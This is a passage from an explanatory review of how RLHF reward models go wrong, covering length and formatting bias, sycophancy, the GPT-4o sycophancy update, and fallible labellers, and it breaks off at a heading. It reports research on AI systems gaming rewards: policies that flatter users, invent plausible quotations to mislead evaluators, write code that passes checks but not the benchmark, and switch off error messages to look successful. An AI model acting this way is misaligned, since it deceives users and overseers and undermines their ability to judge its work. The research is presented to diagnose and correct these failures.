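| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, among eight answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
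| Win rate after PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Preference data favours longer answers only mildly, yet reward model scores correlate strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's prediction for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the predicted gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero, so the model was learning little from them. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. A mild imbalance in length can therefore dominate the scores when the model learns little else from the data.

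To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average scores before and after PPO within each group. Suppose answers of about 100 tokens score 0.5 and answers of about 200 tokens score 1.2, both before and after training. A policy that moves from the first length to the second gains 0.7 points without improving at either length. On WebGPT, 98% of the gain came from such changes in length. The Stack policy had less room to lengthen its answers because they were already close to the length limit.

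The last row of the table comes from runs that replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with a reward based only on answer length. With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5 and one of 156 tokens gets 1. The judges liked the results about as much as those of ordinary PPO. Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain this. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on length won 53%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to make its answers longer by being more descriptive.

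*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scored 4,000 outputs from a fine-tuned model with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF). The scores clearly rose with length. For three reward models, the correlation between score and length on held-out data was between about 0.18 and 0.39. The team also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Without a KL penalty, its summaries became more than four times as long as with one, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

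### Detail or padding?

A correlation between length and score doesn't by itself show that a reward model is biased, because a long answer may deserve its high score. Someone who asks how to change a tyre wants every step, and some users ask for detail. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, accept that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

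Matched pairs give better evidence. Researchers can pad an answer without adding content. If the padded version scores higher, the reward model is rewarding length itself. They can also compare two answers of the same length, one with useful detail and the other with filler. If the detailed answer scores higher, the reward model has learned something about content.

A rougher test, which needs no new answers, splits ordinary preference pairs by whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer. A reward model that always picked the longer one would be right about every pair in the first group and none in the second. Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on part of HH-RLHF and tested them this way. The one built on Qwen2.5-7B was right 80.7% of the time when people had chosen the longer answer and 56.9% when they had chosen the shorter. A Gemma model scored 80.9% and 47.6%,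 so it did worse than guessing on the second group. Length bias may not explain the whole gap, because pairs in the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

Overall accuracy does not reveal a reward model's bias towards length. People chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so favouring longer answers leads the model to the right choice more often than the wrong one.

### The bias in newer reward models

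Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on answers to school mathematics problems. For each problem they took a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. A language model then rewrote the correct answer to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewrite.

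| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model, released in 2023, shows the classic bias. It couldn't tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it usually picked the correct answer once that was the longer one. The four newer models have the opposite problem and often prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. (The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model ought to mark down.)

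Newer reward models can still favour longer answers. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, scores from the Skywork model built on Llama had a correlation of 0.27 with length, though some of that may reflect real quality. When the team scored 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, the correlation between length and score within a prompt averaged 0.10 across the five models, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. That is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, although the prompts were different.

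The old bias is much weaker in the leading public reward models, but developers who train their own can still encounter it. When Zhao and colleagues trained reward models in 2025, ordinary training on an unbalanced dataset produced it.

### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest remedy is a length penalty:

adjusted score = score − α · length

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score requires no retraining, but the penalty per token, α, has to suit every prompt. For example, a developer might find that scores rise by an average of 1 point per 100 tokens and subtract that amount. The same rate would then apply when one user asks for the capital of Australia and another asks how to change a tyre, although the second question needs a longer answer.

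| Answer | Tokens | Original score | Minus a straight line | Minus a curve that levels off at 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, brief | 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Capital, padded | 220 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Tyre, steps missing | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tyre, complete | 350 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The straight line corrects the first ranking but gets the second wrong. It takes 3.5 points from the complete tyre instructions, which puts them below a version that could leave someone stuck at the roadside. The curve gets both rankings right, but only because the reward model's scores reflected a large difference in quality. If the reward model had given the complete instructions 1.4 points, the curve would have put them last too. Both corrections use only length, so they can't account for whether a question needs a long answer.

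In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a length penalty on RM-Bench, subtracting 0.001 points per character from the scores of FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 59.6% on hard comparisons, where the incorrect answer is more elaborate, but fell from 88.4% to 82.4% on easy comparisons, where the correct answer is.

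They then used another reward model, GRM, to label pairs for DPO training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The penalty made the trained model's answers 28% shorter. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model acts as judge, fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers, rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Whether the penalty helped depends on how far the judge favours long answers for their detail rather than their length.

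A length penalty can also make a model less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model. As they raised the penalty from 0 to 8 points per 100 tokens, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, dropped from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, both stayed where they were before this training. Reward models already tend to give low scores to answers that express doubt, and a length penalty discourages doubt further because expressing it takes extra words.

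In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, penalising length during PPO stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred the shorter answers to those from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

### Fitting the curve

A more flexible correction estimates the average score at each length from answers of similar length, then subtracts it from each answer's score. When Shinoda and colleagues applied this to FsfairX, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons jumped to 80.1%, but accuracy on the easy ones fell to 59.6%. The method had overcorrected, so the model now favoured plain answers. Its overall accuracy barely changed.

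One reason is that such a curve pools answers to many prompts, while best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction to five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts. Across all the answers, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models scored longer answers lower after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before.

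Zhao and colleagues instead build the curve into the reward model's training. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. They then train a small second network to predict the reward model's scores, given only the length of each answer. Finally, they train the two networks in turn. The reward model keeps learning from the preference pairs, but its loss now includes the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, so it has to use features other than length to tell good answers from bad.

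The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, and sometimes fell slightly, so a linear penalty would penalise most long answers too heavily. With the Qwen model, accuracy on pairs where people chose the shorter answer rose from 56.9% to 65.7%, and accuracy on the other pairs fell from 80.7% to 73.6%. Some of that fall comes from losing the shortcut of favouring length, but some may come from losing real preferences for detail. When the team used the reward model to label pairs for DPO, the average answer shrank from 254 to 174 tokens. The win rate over the supervised model rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, and the length-controlled rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

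Zhao and colleagues also mention ALBM, a method that analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward to suit it. This at least addresses the problem in the tyre example.

### Removing the shortcut during training

Other methods try to stop the reward model from learning the shortcut. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until, for each difference in length, the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation with length disappeared. The policy trained afterwards wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, worse than always picking the longer answer. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, so the shortcut must have come from something other than the overall imbalance.

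The same team also tried adding training pairs in which the rejected answer was a good answer to a different question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, without lowering accuracy on any of them. But policies trained with these reward models didn't consistently give shorter or better answers.

Another approach, ODIN (2024), adds a second output to the reward model. During training, one output learns the effect of length and the other learns quality. Developers then use only the quality output. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with the Qwen model, where the reward model picked the best of eight answers, ODIN cut the average length of the chosen answer from 148 to 115 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 71.4%. ODIN made little difference with DPO.

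Shen and colleagues use a separate network for the same purpose, with 560 million parameters against the main reward model's 7 billion. They add noise to its input so that it learns little except crude patterns such as length. They train the two networks jointly on the preference data, then discard the small one. For one starting policy, PPO lengthened answers by 34% with an ordinary reward model and by 14% with the main model trained this way. Human judges preferred the answers of the policy trained with the latter 57% of the time. The correlation between score and length fell but did not disappear.

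Causal regularisation starts from a stricter definition of an unbiased score, under which two versions of an answer that differ only in length should get the same score. Ordinary data doesn't contain such pairs, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, enforce a weaker condition. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the loss whenever the distribution of scores differs between bins. A reward model that is unbiased under the stricter definition would meet this condition, but a biased one might meet it too.

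The condition can also be too strong, because giving every length bin the same scores removes a real difference if long answers in the data are better. A second version of the method compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones, so long answers can score higher overall if people choose them more often. Both versions gave better win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

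Wang and colleagues also used the method on other shortcuts, where its drawback is easier to see. They trained models to classify film reviews, using data in which all the positive reviews mentioned a certain topic, such as comedy. On reviews that mentioned the topic, the second version reduced the bias most but lowered average accuracy from 74% to 58%. The first version reduced the bias less but raised accuracy to 88%.

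Finally, developers can edit a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal representations of verbose correct answers and subtract the average for concise ones. The difference is a direction in the model's representations, which they remove before the model computes a score. This raised the Allen AI model's accuracy on verbose answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and removed most of the DeBERTa model's opposite bias. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

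### Lists, bold text and emoji

Formatting, like length, is only sometimes useful. A numbered list makes instructions for changing a tyre easier to follow, but it adds nothing to the name of a capital city. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favoured lists, links, bold text and emoji. Adding less than 1% of biased data was enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format. Best-of-n and online DPO then easily exploited that preference, since changing an answer's layout is usually easier than improving its content. In work by Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, a policy began writing half its answers as lists.

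Shinoda and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers about why leaves change colour. One is short and correct, while the other opens with "Sure!", uses bold text and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the invented explanation slightly higher (−3.03) than the correct one (−3.05).

They also split RewardBench pairs by format, much as Zhao and colleagues had split pairs by length. FsfairX was right 90.8% of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer. Even a 70-billion-parameter model that topped RewardBench showed a gap, scoring 97.9% and 90.7%. FsfairX scored 93.2% when the better answer had more paragraphs and 75.6% when it had fewer. But answers with more paragraphs also tend to be longer, and subtracting a length penalty raised the 75.6% to 86.6%, so much of the apparent preference for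 paragraphs may be length bias. Oprea and Bâra likewise found that surface features had weak effects individually but together influenced what reward models learned.

To reduce several biases at once, Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the prompt. They then held these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. This reversed the ranking of the two answers about leaves. The effects on benchmarks were small, but the method mostly avoided the trade-offs of a length penalty. When FsfairX labelled the pairs for DPO, the method raised both the ordinary and the length-controlled win rates of the Llama model by about 1.5 points.

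Reward models may also respond to the writing style of particular language models, which is harder to define than a feature like bold text. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing, compared with nine others. All five reward models scored certain models' styles somewhat higher or lower. The correlations between style and score averaged only about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Removing a single direction is unlikely to fix this, because style is hard to separate from content.

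### Confident tone

Confidence is easier to test because a few words can change the tone without changing the answer. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. When answers to school mathematics questions were wrong, the four newer reward models scored the hedged version higher less than 6% of the time. So their bias towards a confident tone goes well beyond a preference for clear answers. Removing the direction that represents hedging cut each model's average accuracy loss to less than 4 points, or turned it into a small gain. When a reward model could already identify the right answer, it still usually scored the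 direct version higher.

### Correcting for style in evaluation

RM-Bench and length-controlled win rates are meant to separate style from quality, but neither shows whether a correction has replaced one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show this, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four starting policies for which the same correction gives identical test results. After optimisation, the correction removes the bias cleanly in one case. In the other three, it helps but increases a different bias, moves the bias without helping, or makes the answers worse.

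They therefore recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Measuring sycophancy matters because it can also vary with length. When language models replied to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, their replies were about 125 characters shorter if they took the user's side. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none had reported all the measurements needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

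## What does a reward model learn when the people judging are mistaken?

Length bias is largely the reward model's own error, but even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would favour some bad answers, because people sometimes choose the wrong one. The model is trained to predict what labellers approve of after a fairly brief look, which may differ from what is true or what would be good for them.

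### Random and systematic mistakes

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models carelessness by assuming that a labeller reads a pair properly with probability η and otherwise picks at random:

P(A beats B) = η · p + (1 − η) · 0.5

Here p is the chance that a careful labeller prefers A. If p is 0.8 and η is 0.7, A wins 71% of comparisons instead of 80%. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still wins most comparisons, so with enough labels the reward model will rank the pair correctly.

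Human ratings are often noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts. In one dataset, PRISM, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points for more than half of these pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated labelling errors at rates from 5% to 38%. Reward models got worse as the error rate rose, but those trained as ordinary classifiers declined less than Bradley–Terry models.

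Systematic mistakes are different because most people make them in the same direction. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one sounds more confident and wins 53% of comparisons. Collecting more labels won't change that rate, and a reward model that fits them perfectly will score the confident answer 0.12 higher. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy under this reward multiplies the odds of the confident answer over the other by 3.3, so two answers that started at 50% each end up at 77% and 23%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also warns that reward models can absorb annotators' biases and that optimisation can then amplify them. Checking whether labellers agree doesn't help much, since those who share a mistake will agree with one another.

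### Agreeing with the user

The best-studied systematic mistake judges make is preferring answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

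To see whether human judgements were partly responsible, the team had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, using 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used those features to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

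A second experiment used prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the plain corrections gave no reasons, while the sycophantic answers were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the user's error, the reward model usually scored it above the sycophantic answer. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

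Crowd-workers who compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. They also had no internet access, and some were probably persuaded by the sycophantic answers.

The Claude 2 reward model discouraged sycophancy, but too weakly. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used the reward model to choose the best one. About 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truthfulness chose. Some forms of sycophancy also increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning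 probably contributed.

### How strong is the preference for agreement?

More recent work suggests people's preference for agreement is weaker than these results might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They had a language model grade how agreeable the answers were in three human preference datasets, and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap below is how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

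| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also appears where agreeing was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own prompts, clearly favoured answers that endorsed their invalid moral claims.

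That fits a conjecture by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). They suspect the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to favour an answer that shares it. The three datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them barely tests the conjecture.

A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from a mostly reasonable dataset. If users are usually right, answers that agree with them usually deserve to be preferred, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model may learn to associate agreement itself with reward. It would then reward agreement even when the user is wrong, much as reward models favor longer answers even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

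Public reward models seem to have this problem. For each of many factual prompts, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

They also work out which human choices produce such a gap, assuming unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter:

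average score gap = average of log( P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins) )

The average gap can favour correction even when agreeing answers win more often. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, very clear correction only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average gap is −0.09, slightly in favour of correction, because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the mild preferences against the other nine.

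Fein and colleagues measured how often a user's wrong suggestion led a reward model to misjudge questions it otherwise judged correctly. Across five reward models, this happened 22% to 55% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 25% to 87% of the time on school mathematics. They tried removing the direction that represents agreement from the models' internal representations, as they had done for verbosity, but the results were inconsistent. One Skywork model's rate on another benchmark fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while the Allen AI model's rate on mathematics rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

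People may also approve of answers that are bad for them, even when no fact is in dispute. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed conflicts with other people. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. A reward model that learned to predict those ratings correctly would prefer the sycophantic answers.

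### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.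 Neither account gives measurements of how much each change contributed, so the role of the thumbs ratings is OpenAI's best guess.

Offline evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user response, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it measured much the same short-term approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

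The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

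### Wrong answers that look right

Besides giving sycophantic answers that appeal to what users already believe, a policy can learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check each one and could write and run their own tests.

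For the reading task, the team trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too little human data for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, a check similar to the one their evaluators used.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
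| Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before and after RLHF | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more correct, but people approved of them more often. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Evaluators put similar effort into judging answers before and after RLHF, and slightly more after it on programming, but the answers themselves changed. The original model's bad arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, whereas the trained model's were consistent and included plausible invented quotations and statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so people relied on their own simple tests, which those programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator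 wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models' answers improved and misled people far less often. So the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by today's standards, and the study doesn't show how well people would have judged the answers with much more time.

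### When people see only part of the work

Sometimes the labeller judges correctly from the information available, but that information is incomplete. This matters more as AI systems do longer tasks with software tools, because much of the work is hidden from the labeller. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people judge what they see by its expected value, given their beliefs about what they don't see.

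The paper's main example is an AI agent that can install some software normally, try to install it with error messages switched off, or skip the job. The labeller sees only the log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, a failure without one −6 (because nobody knows to fix it), and skipping the job 0. Half of all attempts fail. When the log is empty, the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent suppressed an error and a 90% chance that it skipped the job, and so values an empty log at −0.6.

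| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors switched off | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the job | 0 | −0.6 |

A reward model that fits this labeller's choices perfectly will favour switching off the errors. More labels from the same log won't change that.

A more suspicious labeller would help. If the labeller thought there was a 90% chance that an empty log came from a failed installation, they would value it at −5.4, and installing normally would score higher. But suspicion can cause a different problem when a successful installation normally produces no message, a case Lang and colleagues also describe. If the labeller distrusts the empty log, the agent scores higher by printing a long log that nobody wants to read.

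They call the first problem deceptive inflation, where people overestimate the result by more than they would under the best policy. They call the second overjustification, where the agent accepts a worse result so that people underestimate it less. They prove that if RLHF finds a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show at least one of these problems when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof, which also covers DPO, assumes that the same events always produce the same view.

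If developers knew exactly what labellers believed about the parts they couldn't see, they could build those beliefs into the reward model. This led to the best policy in three of four small simulations, while ordinary RLHF did so in none. In the fourth, the labellers' choices didn't contain enough information to identify the true reward. Real people's beliefs are much harder to write down than those of simulated labellers.

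### Better labellers and more time

Hiring experts as judges should reduce the mistakes that come from not knowing the subject, and in the GPT-4o episode some expert testers sensed a problem that hadn't shown up in users' ratings. But experience isn't always enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had OpenAI's contractors review code containing bugs that other contractors had inserted. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. They could run the code and consult manuals, yet they caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. The team attributes this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

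*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when their training preferences were verified and annotators had clear guidelines. It also found that language models were more reliable annotators than people for mathematics and code.

Giving annotators more time should reduce oversights, though the evidence is thin. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked how people read a prompt and two answers. The annotators rarely went back to the prompt. They agreed more when they reread an answer, but less when they spent a long time reading, perhaps because difficult pairs take longer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who spent more time checking AI suggestions also changed more things that were already right.

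In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, but the policy trained with it still became better at misleading people who had three minutes. Careful training labels therefore don't guarantee that a policy's mistakes will be easy to see. People also can't find an error message that was never written to the log, however much time they have.

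### Tools and AI-written critiques

Labellers can look things up, but this may not reduce their factual errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help with fact-checking. Search results alone made no measurable difference, and neither did a debate between AI models, possibly because people ignored them. When an AI assistant was wrong, seeing its verdict, or its evidence and reasoning, made people less accurate than they were without help. Tools may be more useful to AI judges. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave them web search and the ability to run code, which improved their judgements on many tasks but not all.

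Another option is to have a language model point out an answer's faults before a person judges it. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for code. They tried it on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic flagged a problem, people who read the critique judged in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second labellers who checked "flawless" answers without critiques made that judgement in 6% of cases. The comparison slightly favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors that people had missed.

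Critics also report bugs that don't exist. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They reported fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than people working alone. The team didn't test whether the resulting labels train a better policy, and they warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases. If every labeller uses the same critic, its mistakes appear throughout the data and no longer average out.

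Research on other tasks gives reason for caution. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the benefit of combining them depends on their making different errors and on having a way to exploit the difference. A critic with accurate information about a Python library can make up for a labeller who doesn't know it, but it helps less if the same confident argument persuades both.

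For sycophancy, developers can correct the reward instead of the labels. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement with a false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from making such agreement more common. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had. It also requires a detector for answers that endorse a false belief, and a policy trained against that detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't yet tested the penalty in training.

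Catching hidden failures requires a fuller record of what the system did, because a critic that reads the same empty log as the labeller has no error to point out. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements of partial records with a few expensive judgements of complete ones. Another option they suggest is letting people question the system about what they can't see, although nobody yet knows how to make sure its answers are true.

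## Can one score stand for people who disagree?

Labellers can disagree without any of them making a mistake, because one wants a short answer and another wants detail, or because they hold different values. A single score cannot represent this disagreement. In the Bradley–Terry model, everyone shares one scale, and a labeller who picks the lower-scoring answer is a random exception. Oprea and Bâra, for instance, describe labellers' different tastes for detail and strict refusals as a source of noise in the training data.

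If disagreement is only noise, enough labels will average it out. But if labellers actually prefer different answers, combining their labels amounts to holding a vote, and the winning answer can depend on the voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that treats labellers as voters and answers as candidates.

### Preferences that go in a circle

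Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair splits two to one.

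Each person in this example has a consistent ranking. The circle, called a Condorcet cycle, appears only when the rankings are combined. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, a set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if there are no such cycles.

It is less clear how common cycles are. When Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the mixtures were cyclic. They also prove that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, if each person's ranking is drawn independently from a particular random model. Real people often agree that one answer is terrible, which should make cycles rarer. A cycle among poor answers also does little harm if a better answer beats them all.

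### When the majority's favourite comes second

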